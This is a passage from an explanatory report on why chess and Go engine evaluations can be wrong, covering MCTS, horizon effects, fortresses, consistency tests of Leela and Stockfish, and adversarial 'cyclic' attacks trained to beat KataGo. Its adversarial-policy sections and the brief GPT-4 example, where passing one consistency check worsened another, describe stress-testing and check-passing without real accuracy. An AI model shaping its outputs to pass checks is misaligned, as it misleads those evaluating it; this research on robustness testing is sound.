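MCTS can go wrong here even if every evaluation is correct, because it averages the positions it has seen. Take a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, and compare a move that wins with one that loses. The table shows how many of the later positions are won for the player who chose:

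| Single moves after the choice | After the winning move | After the losing move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% | 6.3 points |
| 6 | 34.4% | 32.8% | 1.6 points |

The difference between the two moves halves with each step deeper into the tree, so a search that spreads its passes evenly spends most of them where the two look almost the same. To choose correctly, it has to concentrate on the best replies. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that a search with a large enough exploration setting will fail in this way even with perfect evaluations. For a search of 100 passes, their proof requires a setting of about 330, far higher than anyone would use, but in their experiments the problem appeared at much lower settings.

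They also tried to measure the critical rate of chess. Using Stockfish 13 at depth 20, they found that in 40–50% of positions, more than nine tenths of the alternatives to the best move were mistakes. This probably overstates how many alternatives are mistakes, because they counted any positive score as a win and any negative score as a loss. If the best move scored +0.10 and all the others scored −0.10, the critical rate would be 1, even though all of those moves might draw in real chess.

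The experiment also leaves out much of what helps a modern engine. Its evaluations vary at random between neighbouring positions, and its search, unlike Leela's and KataGo's, has no prior to steer it towards good moves. It shows that MCTS can get worse with more time, but not that Leela does so in ordinary positions. KataGo's accuracy on the 22 Go endgame problems rose and then fell, which is more relevant to practical use, although the cause may have been different. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting accuracy against search effort before relying on MCTS in a new field. This requires positions with known answers, so it was possible in the endgame studies but isn't for someone analysing a middlegame.

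### Beyond the horizon

An engine that stops at a fixed depth can also rate a move that only delays a loss as if it prevented the loss. Suppose Black's bishop is trapped and White will capture it on the sixth ply of a six-ply search. Black can first give up a pawn with a threat that White has to answer, which pushes the capture back to the eighth ply. The search no longer reaches the capture, so the engine gives up the pawn and later loses the bishop as well. Programmers call this the *horizon effect*.

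Two more plies would expose this mistake, though a longer series of threats could hide it again. Engines reduce the problem with a *quiescence search*, which plays out pending captures before evaluating a position. Silver and colleagues explain that programmers trust a raw evaluation only in quiet positions. Crafty used a quiescence search in the champions study, but such a search doesn't help when the delaying moves are quiet or the loss develops slowly.

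A *fortress* is harder for an engine to recognize. In a fortress, one side has less material but can hold the position for ever, so there is no hidden event for a deeper search to find. Here is a simple example:

- **White:** king on f5, bishop on e4, pawn on h5
- **Black:** king on h8

The game is a draw, even though White is four points ahead by the usual count, three for the bishop and one for the pawn. White can never drive Black's king out of the corner. The pawn has to promote on h8, a dark square, and White's bishop moves only on light squares. Neither the bishop nor the pawn can attack h8. White's king could attack it only from g7, g8 or h7, which are all next to one another. If Black's king is on one of them, White's king can't legally stand on either of the others, so Black can always go back to h8. From h8, Black either has a legal move to one of the three squares or is stalemated,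 which is also a draw. If the pawn promotes while Black's king is next to h8, the king captures the new piece.

This short argument covers every possible line. An engine that only counts material and has no tablebase would score the position at +4 at depth 10, because it would find many lines in which White keeps the bishop and the pawn. At depth 40 it would find longer lines of the same kind and give the same score. White can avoid repeating the position by moving the bishop, and can restart the fifty-move count by pushing the pawn, so the engine might have to look about 300 plies ahead before every line ended in a draw.

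A tablebase shows at once that this position is a draw, and a modern network may well have learned the pattern. Fortresses with many pieces are the practical problem, because no tablebase covers them and the network may not have been trained on anything similar. The score can stay high at every depth, and an analyst who takes a stable score as confirmation will become more confident in the wrong result.

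How a score changes with depth can sometimes reveal a fortress. Guid and Bratko note that engines' scores in won positions tend to rise with depth, as the search gets closer to winning more material or giving checkmate. In their positions that Crafty scored above +2 at depth 12, the average score rose from 2.64 at depth 3 to 3.68 at depth 12. Some of this rise comes from selecting positions by their final score, but a large advantage that stays flat through many extra plies is still suspicious. Playing the position out is another useful check. If the stronger side makes no progress in dozens of moves, the position may be a fortress, or the engine may have failed to find a way to break through.

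The Stockfish team reports that version 18 detects stalemates and evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions. The team attributes part of the improvement to a feature called Correction History, which adjusts the engine's evaluations using patterns found during the search. If the search repeatedly scores a certain kind of position below the network's first estimate, the engine can lower its estimates for similar positions elsewhere in the tree. It can therefore use a draw found in one line to adjust its evaluation of similar lines that it has not searched to the end.

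This changes how the engine uses its search, so it may help where extra depth would not. However, the team gives no error rate for fortresses, and the method can correct the network's first estimate only when the search result differs from it. If every line ends with White still a bishop ahead and no draw in sight, the result will match that estimate and the score will not change.

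## Equivalent positions judged differently: tests with and without a stronger engine

If an engine misjudges a fortress at every depth, a longer search won't reveal the error. Another way to look for errors is to change the position in a way that can't affect who is winning, such as swapping the colours of all the pieces and giving the move to the other side. An engine that scores the two versions differently has misjudged at least one of them. Two groups of researchers built tests on this idea, one with a stronger engine as referee and one without.

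### Adding stones that don't matter

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, changed Go positions by adding one or two stones where they made no difference, inside territory that one player already controlled. In one position, KataGo with 50 simulations chose a move that kills a group of white stones. After the researchers added a black stone and a white one, KataGo preferred to save four black stones and let the white group live. Even amateurs can see that killing the white group is better, but in the changed position KataGo's prior for that move was so low that 50 simulations did not reveal how good it was.

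To find such cases automatically, a program has to confirm that the added stones are harmless and that the new move is bad. Go has no ground truth to settle either point, so Lan and colleagues used KataGo with 800 simulations as an "examiner". They used it to test KataGo itself, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI.

Let s be the original position and s′ the changed one. V is the examiner's estimate of the winning chance of the player to move, from 0 to 1, and v is the estimate of the program under test. The two positions count as equivalent if the same player is to move and

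|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1

With two added stones, each also had to pass this test alone, so two important stones could not cancel each other out.

The program's evaluation counts as an error if it was close to the examiner's before the change and far from it afterwards:

|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5

For moves, let a be the program's choice in the original position and a′ its choice in the changed one. Q is the examiner's estimate of the winning chance after a given move. The new choice counts as an error if

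|Q(s, a) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |Q(s′, a′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5

The new move must therefore lower the chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. Lan and colleagues also required the old move to be good in both positions and the new one to be bad in both, so that a person could compare the two directly.

### A hint for the examiner

When KataGo was the program under test, the examiner used the same network. If the added stones lower the network's prior for the right move, the examiner starts with the same lowered prior, and even 800 simulations may not make up for it. The examiner would then score the changed position too low, and the added stones would wrongly appear to have mattered.

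Lan and colleagues therefore gave the examiner a hint, which was its own best move from the original position. They made it evaluate the changed position after that move, and replaced V(s′) with

max(V(s′), 1 − V(s′ after the hinted move))

The subtraction is necessary because it is then the opponent's turn. The larger number is right because the player may play the hinted move but doesn't have to.

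Suppose the examiner gives the original position 0.90 but misses the best move in the changed one and gives it 0.30. The difference is 0.60, so the pair fails the equivalence test. After the hinted move, the examiner gives the opponent 0.12, which makes the player's chance 0.88. The difference is now 0.02, so the pair passes. If the program under test gives the changed position 0.25, its value is 0.63 below the examiner's 0.88, which counts as an error.

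In this example, the longer search did not correct the shorter one because both missed the move. The correction came from the network's evaluation of the original position, so it depends on the two positions being equivalent. If an added stone changes the result and the examiner doesn't notice, the test will count a justified change in evaluation as an error, so the researchers also had people check a sample.

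### Fifty simulations and nineteen games

Lan and colleagues tested KataGo with different amounts of search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. The table gives the share of games in which they found at least one error. They tried two stones only if one had failed.

| KataGo's simulations | Evaluation, one stone | Evaluation, up to two | Move, one stone | Move, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
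| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

The 68% in the last row is the share of games (13 out of 19) in which the program found an error, not the share of positions KataGo gets wrong. There are hundreds of thousands of ways to add the stones in a game, and with 50 simulations the program tried about 90,000 changed positions per game on average. The errors are therefore rare, but a program that looks for them can find one in most games.

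Search clearly helped, but only after the first few simulations. With one added stone, KataGo chose a bad move in more games with 5 simulations than with none. The difference is only three games, but Leela's search followed the same pattern in a pawn ending. The experiment stops at 50 simulations, which an analyst's engine exceeds almost immediately, so we can't tell from it how often the errors remain after a search of ordinary length.

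Although KataGo beats Leela Zero in over 99% of games when both use 800 simulations, it was not always harder to mislead. Without search, KataGo was better than Leela Zero at resisting bad moves, but added stones distorted its evaluation more often.

Part of the cause was that these networks receive the latest moves as well as the board, although the history of a game hardly ever affects who is winning. The added stones looked like the latest moves, which affected the networks' judgment. In the example with the white group, KataGo's network found the killing move without search when given a different last move. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's priors over two orders of the same moves, the share of games with a bad move fell from 84% to 58% in the tests with one added stone.

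Lan and colleagues did not try to reach these positions in games. Other researchers have trained opponents that lead KataGo into losing positions, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that such opponents still won after KataGo had extra training meant to stop them.

### What amateurs could confirm

The researchers showed 100 randomly chosen examples to three amateur players, ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan. In 90% of them, the amateurs quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless. In the other 10%, they agreed after more thought and discussion. One of those stones seemed useful because it could capture an enemy stone, and the players had to count both sides' territory to see that it changed nothing.

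They also judged the moves. When the program had used no search, they confirmed in 100% of cases that its new move turned a win into a loss. When it had used search, they could confirm only 70%. (The paper's abstract gives the 90% as the share of examples with an obviously inferior move, and gives 58%, the rate for evaluations, as the rate for losing moves.)

These results are good evidence that many of the errors are real, since the amateurs did not depend on KataGo's network. But the amateurs saw the original move beside the new one, which made the task much easier than finding the error themselves and may have suggested the answer. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 examples involved search.

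The 30% that the amateurs did not confirm may also be errors. Search removes the mistakes that are easiest to see, so those that remain tend to be subtle. In one case, the program let a group of white stones die, but the amateurs could not work out whether the group was lost. The only evidence in such cases is the examiner's verdict, and humans are least able to confirm the errors of the strongest engines.

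A weak program can sometimes confirm that a stronger program's move is bad. Lan and colleagues repeated the experiment on NoGo, a game on a Go board in which captures are illegal. The judge was an older kind of program that had lost all 1,000 of its games against the network under test. In 10 of 20 games, they found a mistake by the network that this judge could recognize.

### Four checks with no referee

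Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, did without an examiner. They used only changes whose effect on the value follows from the rules of chess, and then compared an engine's verdicts with each other. They ran four checks:

- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning, so the evaluation should stay the same.
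- Recommended move: the evaluation should also stay about the same after the engine's own first choice, because it already assumes the best play.
- Mirroring: if White and Black exchange positions, each side should receive the other's evaluation.
- Rotation and reflection: without pawns or castling, the direction of the board doesn't matter, so the engine should give the same evaluation whichever way round the pieces stand.

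The recommended-move check is less strict than the others. An uncertain evaluation has to move towards a win, draw or loss as the game goes on, so Fluri and colleagues ignored small changes.

They tested Leela with 400 nodes per search. For three of the checks they used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. For rotation they generated 200,000 positions with eight pieces, turned each one seven ways and recorded the largest difference. On Leela's scale from −1 to +1, a difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the whole range. The table shows how often the difference exceeded each threshold:

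| Check | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | < 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Large contradictions were rare. The 0.03% for recommended moves is about 120 of 400,000 positions. But in the worst examples of rotation and mirroring, the engine's estimate of the player's winning chances differed by up to 69 percentage points between two boards that a beginner can see are equivalent.

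The rows aren't directly comparable. The rotation test had seven chances to produce a large difference, and its positions look nothing like those in Leela's training games. Leela's low rate for mirroring is probably partly due to its design. Its network always receives the board from the perspective of the player to move, so a position and its mirror image are almost the same input, and the mirroring check tests little.

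A contradiction also does not show which evaluation is wrong. If Leela gives a player a 90% chance of winning on one board and 30% on the same board rotated, the truth could be near either number, or both could be far off. A seven-piece tablebase could have settled the question if the positions in the rotation test had one piece fewer.

Lan and colleagues' method has the advantage of using an examiner to identify which verdict is wrong, but its conclusion holds only if the examiner is right. Fluri and colleagues' checks support a weaker conclusion, without identifying which verdict is wrong. Because they need no examiner, they would also work on an engine stronger than any other.

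### From 68% to 0% in one move

In the most striking failure, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. When Fluri and colleagues played the move and ran Leela again, it gave Black a 0% chance, because the move let White force checkmate.

Leela calculates a winning chance from its evaluation q and its estimate d of the chance of a draw:

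Winning chance = (q + 1 − d) / 2

Leela's first evaluation gave a 68% chance of winning. The other 32% could be anything from all draws to all losses, so the evaluation was between +0.36 and +0.68, on a scale where a certain loss is −1. If the second evaluation was close to −1, the two differed by about 1.4 to 1.7, which makes this one of fewer than 40 cases in the 400,000 positions where the difference was above 1.0.

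In this case we can tell which verdict was wrong, because the forced checkmate proves that the rook move Leela recommended loses. The contradiction alone would show only that 68% and 0% can't both be right. The checkmate doesn't prove that Black stood badly before the move. Black may have had a different move that kept good winning chances, in which case 68% would have been a fair estimate for the position but far too high for the rook move.

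The recommended-move check also resembles a longer search more than the other checks do, because the first search divided its 400 nodes among all of Black's moves, while the second used all 400 on positions after the rook move. A user can run the same test on any important evaluation by playing the engine's main line for a few moves and watching for a sudden change in the score.

### Eight times the search

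Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search:

| Nodes | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | < 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | < 0.01% |

Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 nodes to 3,200, cut the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. The decline is almost a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. If it continued, cutting the failures to a tenth would take roughly 13 times as much search for the larger differences and 80 times as much for the smallest.

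The number of larger contradictions fell faster, however, and with 1,600 nodes the researchers found no difference above 0.75. These are small searches, so the results are only weak evidence of how consistent Leela is after examining millions of positions.

The average error rate on positions from ordinary games may also be too optimistic if someone, such as an opponent, has a reason to seek out the engine's weak points. In a separate test of rotation with 1,600 nodes, the researchers compared random positions with ones produced by a genetic algorithm. Over 20 generations, the algorithm kept the positions with the largest differences in evaluation, exchanged pieces between them and made small random changes. Differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of the random positions and in 0.2% to 0.5% of the algorithm's positions across three runs.

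Stockfish also failed all four checks. Fluri and colleagues gave it about 81,000 nodes to match Leela's playing strength at 400 nodes. Its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of mirrored positions. They warn against comparing this rate directly with Leela's 0.01%, because Stockfish's scores convert too readily to near-certain wins and losses.

An older, hand-designed evaluation gave almost the same rate, 4.5%, with 81,000 nodes. With about fifty times as much search, the rate fell to 1.4%. The researchers took this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation.

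### Why Stockfish contradicts itself

Another group reported similar contradictions in 2023, using Stockfish 15 at depth 10. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) reproduced those results in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, then tried greater depths and more realistic positions. In software engineering, metamorphic testing means checking a program's answers against each other when nobody knows the right answer.

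In one of the study's examples, from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish scored the position at +0.66 at depth 20. With the colours swapped, it gave −2.17 instead of −0.66, so it scored the same advantage as slight in one version and decisive in the other. The two scores had agreed within the study's tolerance at every depth from 12 to 19, so an analyst who ran this check at depth 19 would have found nothing wrong. They agreed again from depth 25 to 30.

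Martin and colleagues traced many of the contradictions to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Mirroring the board changes that order, and Stockfish's rules for shortening unpromising lines depend on what it has already searched. They modified Stockfish to list corresponding moves in the same order on both boards. At depth 10, this removed 95% of the contradictions in the mirrored random positions and 64% of those in positions from Lichess games.

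At depth 20, the same change removed only 10% and 5% of them completely, although it reduced about half to less than 0.4 pawns. In the most extreme cases, which made up over 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of the Lichess ones, Stockfish found a forced checkmate on one board and missed it on the other. As with Leela's rook move, the checkmate shows which evaluation was wrong. It also shows that the order in which Stockfish lists the moves can affect whether it finds a win by a given depth.

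Searching deeper usually resolved the disagreement in realistic positions. Martin and colleagues ran Stockfish on 200 of them for up to 15 minutes each, and in every case the contradictions stopped beyond some depth. But in the original collection, which includes many random positions and puzzles, contradictions between mirrored boards became more common as depth increased from 10 to 20.

They conclude that the behaviour is "a feature, not a bug". Forcing a consistent order would slow the program down without making it play better. That is reasonable for a program built to win games, but someone who uses the score to judge a position still has two incompatible scores at depth 20. The size of the gap gives that person a rough idea of how far the score depends on accidents of the search.

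### Consistent and still wrong

The modified Stockfish also shows how an engine can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. If it lists the moves in the same order on both boards, it will tend to make the same mistake on both. An engine that scored every position as level would pass all four of Fluri and colleagues' checks, even though its scores would not distinguish good positions from bad ones.

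The fortress with the bishop and the pawn on h5 is a more realistic case. An engine that only counts material scores it +4 for White, or +4 for Black if the colours are swapped, and the score stays at +4 after the engine's recommended move. None of these checks would expose the error, because the engine makes the same mistake in every version of the position. The 200 positions in which Stockfish's contradictions disappeared may include errors of this kind, and Martin and colleagues had no independent reference that could reveal them.

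Even so, consistency could be a useful sign of accuracy on average. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran similar checks on six language models from late 2025, five of them without step-by-step reasoning. Each model scored 500 positions without pawns and the same positions turned by 180 degrees. The best model gave scores within 300 centipawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. The models often rejected the turned position as illegal, and in 818 answers the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, which was never true. This supports Pleiss and colleagues' view that language models often misread the board.

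On the other checks, ranking the models by consistency or by closeness to Stockfish gave the same order, except that the first two swapped places. This is weak evidence, because there were only six models and one of the consistency measures used Stockfish's scores. The study also mixes the two methods, because Hu and colleagues kept only pairs that Stockfish scored almost alike at depth 10. They needed a test like this for the 223 pairs in which turning the board had removed a right to castle. In the other pairs, both positions had the same value under the rules, so the filter could only remove pairs that Stockfish scored inconsistently.

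Forecasting allows a better test, because the outcomes eventually become known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) compared language models' consistency with their Brier scores, which measure the squared error of their predicted probabilities. Some consistency measures correlated strongly with accuracy.

That relationship may not last if developers train or instruct a system to pass the checks. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each forecasting question, so that its probabilities for an event and for its opposite would add up to 100%. Serious failures of that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious disagreements between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

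## KataGo and the cyclic attack: ten million visits and still wrong

Consistency checks can miss an error that an engine makes in every version of a position, but an opponent who exploits the error will expose it by winning games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo by exploiting such errors. A novice can beat this program, but it won most of its games against KataGo even when KataGo used ten million search visits per move.

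### Groups that form a loop

In Go, neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the whole group. When two groups surround each other and neither can escape, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and usually the group with more liberties survives.

A *cyclic group* is one whose stones form a closed loop, usually around a few enemy stones. A loop follows the same rules as any other group, and a person counts its liberties the same way. But KataGo often judges that a loop is safe when the loop is close to being captured.

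David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network misjudges loops because it may count liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a loop, the information can return to a stone already counted without the network detecting the repeat. Suppose a loop has three liberties and the stones attacking it have five. The attacker wins this race even if the loop's owner moves first. If the network counts each of the loop's liberties twice, the count becomes six against five, and the loop seems safe.

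Wang and colleagues found evidence that the loop itself causes the error, though this is only a hypothesis. They took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the loop. The change did not affect the best move or the safety of any group, and it altered the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo's network still evaluated the two boards very differently.

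### Training an opponent for one target

The attacking program started from a random network and learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo rather than itself, training only on its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers needed to be able to run the network but not to see how it worked inside. They began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved, then gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits.

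The first attacker won through a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and people then agree on which stones are dead. The rules KataGo was using have no such agreement, so a few stray enemy stones can stop a player from scoring a large area. KataGo, playing without search, passed when it expected to win by about 134 points. The attacker passed too, and KataGo lost by 86 points on average. With a search of only eight visits, KataGo won about 85% of games against this attacker, and a rule against passing early stopped the attack completely.

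The researchers then trained a second attacker against KataGo with the new rule in place, and it discovered the cyclic attack. In a typical game, the attacker plays poor moves from the start, and KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The attacker places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds KataGo's encircling stones, which by then form a loop, and eventually captures them.

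This attacker played about a million training games and used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It was still a weak Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

### How much the search helps

The table shows how often the attacker beat KataGo, without the passing rule, at different amounts of search:

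| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human with more than about 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The last row covers only 50 games, so the true figure could plausibly be from 58% to 84%. The drop from 82% to 72% may therefore be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large for that.

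The attacker's win rate falls partly because of its own mistakes. It predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo were not searching, and these predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. In 50 games at a million visits, the attacker lost nine, but in five of those it had trapped a loop and then let it escape. KataGo therefore reached a lost position in at least 46 of the 50 games.

To measure the effect of search more directly, a Go expert on the team, Kellin Pelrine, went through ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. In each game, Pelrine found the last position in which KataGo could still have won. The researchers then gave KataGo more time on those positions:

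| Visits | Positions where KataGo chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

The ten games came from an earlier version of the attacker, which had trained only against searches of up to 256 visits, so they are limited evidence that a patient user could avoid most of the errors. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost to the final version while using a million visits per move. It chose a losing move in all five.

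The final attacker's traps take longer to close. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game in 25 of the earlier attacker's wins, and 8.4 moves after it in 25 of the final attacker's wins against ten million visits. The final attacker learned to hide the capture from longer searches by training against them, whereas a chess engine that pushes a loss beyond its horizon does so by accident.

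The five positions were bound to be difficult because they came from games that KataGo lost even with a million visits, so they don't show how often a billion visits would fail in general. Wang and colleagues conclude that search is a valid way to make an engine more robust but won't make it fully robust on its own, and both sets of positions support this.

### The finished game as a reference

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the capture.

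Much of this confidence was justified as a judgement of the position. Until move 189 of one game that the researchers analysed in detail, KataGo could still have saved its loop and won by a huge margin. Its 99% estimate was reasonable assuming correct play, but badly wrong as a forecast of the result against this opponent. After move 189, KataGo could no longer save the loop, so a high estimate was wrong both as a judgement of the position and as a forecast.

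The finished game exposed the error. The loop had been captured, and the rules determined the winner without any engine's evaluation. The result didn't show which move lost the game, so the researchers relied on Pelrine to identify it. The team thought the saving moves were simple enough that someone who had played for only a few months might have found them. A person can often check such a capture by counting liberties, so nobody needed a longer search to see what KataGo had missed.

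A finished game is much less informative if KataGo plays both sides. The researchers built a position in which Black has several separated groups and will capture a large white group if they all join up. Black can always win by joining two groups whenever White plays between them, and joining any pair otherwise. But when KataGo played itself from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. Someone who judged the position by these games would think Black was only slightly ahead.

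Cyclic groups pose the same problem. With KataGo on both sides, neither player would attack the loop, and the results would seem to confirm the 99% estimate. This is why it mattered that the opponent, though far weaker at ordinary Go, had learned to play differently from KataGo.

### The same weakness in other engines

The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these engines.

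Pelrine did much better after studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, the strongest program then available on the server. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. KataGo and Leela Zero also lost to Pelrine at 100,000 visits per move.

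The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as having this weakness. A user who doubted KataGo's evaluation of a loop could have checked it with several of these engines and got the same wrong answer. Shared data could explain common errors in Stockfish and Leela, but these Go engines most clearly share their design and training method.

### Three attempts at a defence

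Wu responded in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search. But after more training against the new networks, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops of stones.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence again on later networks, along with two others. For each, they trained a new attacker. The table shows how often the defended network lost with 65,536 visits per move:

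| Network | Defence | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A year of training that included cyclic positions | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from newer attacks added | 56% |
| KataGo, modified by the researchers | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| New engine | A transformer in place of KataGo's usual kind of network | 78% |

The May 2024 network was not necessarily worse than the one from December. Training on positions from the latest attacks had worked well against those attacks. An attacker that had won 65% of games against the December network with 4,096 visits won only 3% against the May network. The researchers then trained another attacker, which won 56% of games at 65,536 visits by making KataGo form a larger, longer loop. Training this attacker, including the earlier training it built on, took 9% as much computing power as training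 the network it beat.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker. With a modest search, the final version lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. It lost 42% of its games to a new attacker, which had used about a quarter as much computing power.

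Longer search protected this version better against some of the other attacks. A separately trained attacker beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another attack, on the December 2023 network, did not involve a loop. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing. That attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits but far fewer when KataGo searched longer. The cyclic attacks in the table are the ones that still worked after a long search.

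The new loops were similar enough that a person who knew how to stop one could almost certainly stop them all. The usual defense is to capture the small group inside the loop before the opponent captures the loop. KataGo had learned to handle particular loops but not this general defense.

### Why self-play may leave the gap

KataGo's network was *convolutional*, so each layer combined information from nearby points. That fits Wu's explanation, in which the network passes a count around the loop from stone to stone. A *transformer*, the kind of network behind most large language models, can compare distant points directly, so it might have avoided the problem.

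Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go from scratch. It won two of three games against professionals but lost 78% of games to an attacker trained to beat it. The original attacker, which had never played a transformer, also won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. On an 11×11 board, the researchers set up a loop in a position that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer put White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the loop, that estimate fell to 1.7%. With the loop intact, a search of 2,048 visits corrected the estimate to 6.5%.

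The transformer's failure suggests that the convolutional design is not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. An engine that plays only copies of itself rarely has to defend a loop against an opponent that can attack it well. If both copies evaluate the loop as safe, more self-play improves the engine in the positions it reaches but does little to correct that evaluation. The transformer fits this pattern, since it became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it became stronger.

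But a lack of suitable opponents can't be the whole explanation. Over nine rounds of attack and defence, KataGo played many games in which its judgement of a loop decided the result, and it still failed against new loops. The network may have trouble learning the general rule even from good examples. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether the cause is self-play or neural networks more generally, and they don't rule out that a deeper transformer would do better. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but did not test this.

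### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has since moved to transformers. On September 15, 2026, KataGo's training site reported that training with the new models appeared fast and healthy, but that they were probably still weaker than they should be. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, has already adopted the strongest of them. Its *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports significantly stronger analysis from the same number of playouts, with "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but gives no results for cyclic groups.

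We can't infer from the earlier experiments how the 2026 networks would do against a new attacker. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was not trained on KataGo's collection of cyclic positions and was much weaker than KataGo's best networks. The May 2024 network was trained on those positions and was far above human strength, but it still lost more than half its games. Greater strength alone therefore doesn't show that the weakness is gone.

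Go Magic's adaptation of a podcast interview with Wu lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of alternative networks, describes a broader weakness. A note from April 2025 warns that a very small network may play badly when large groups or capturing races are involved, and that Go networks in general already have this problem to a lesser degree.

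### Does it matter for ordinary moves?

One objection is that these positions rarely arise in normal play, and Wang and colleagues agree that cyclic groups are very uncommon there. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo for years, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. The attacker also has to play many bad moves to set up the trap, which a player trying to win in the usual way would avoid.

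This is a good reply for someone reviewing an ordinary game. If KataGo ranks one opening move above another, the cyclic attack is almost no reason to doubt it. There is also some evidence that its verdicts are reliable on average. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between models' scores on KataGo-Bench-1K, which presumably uses KataGo's choices as the answers, and their ratings from games against each other. Since the ratings come from wins and losses, this supports KataGo as a judge of who plays better, though not of any particular move.

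KataGo's opening books for the 9×9 board show how its evaluations of single positions change with more analysis. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that the great majority of lines evaluated as draws remained draws in a much larger edition. The evaluations of most inferior moves shifted closer to a certain win or loss, but those of some variations changed much more. The cyclic attack can't explain these larger changes, because the attackers won with it only on larger boards.

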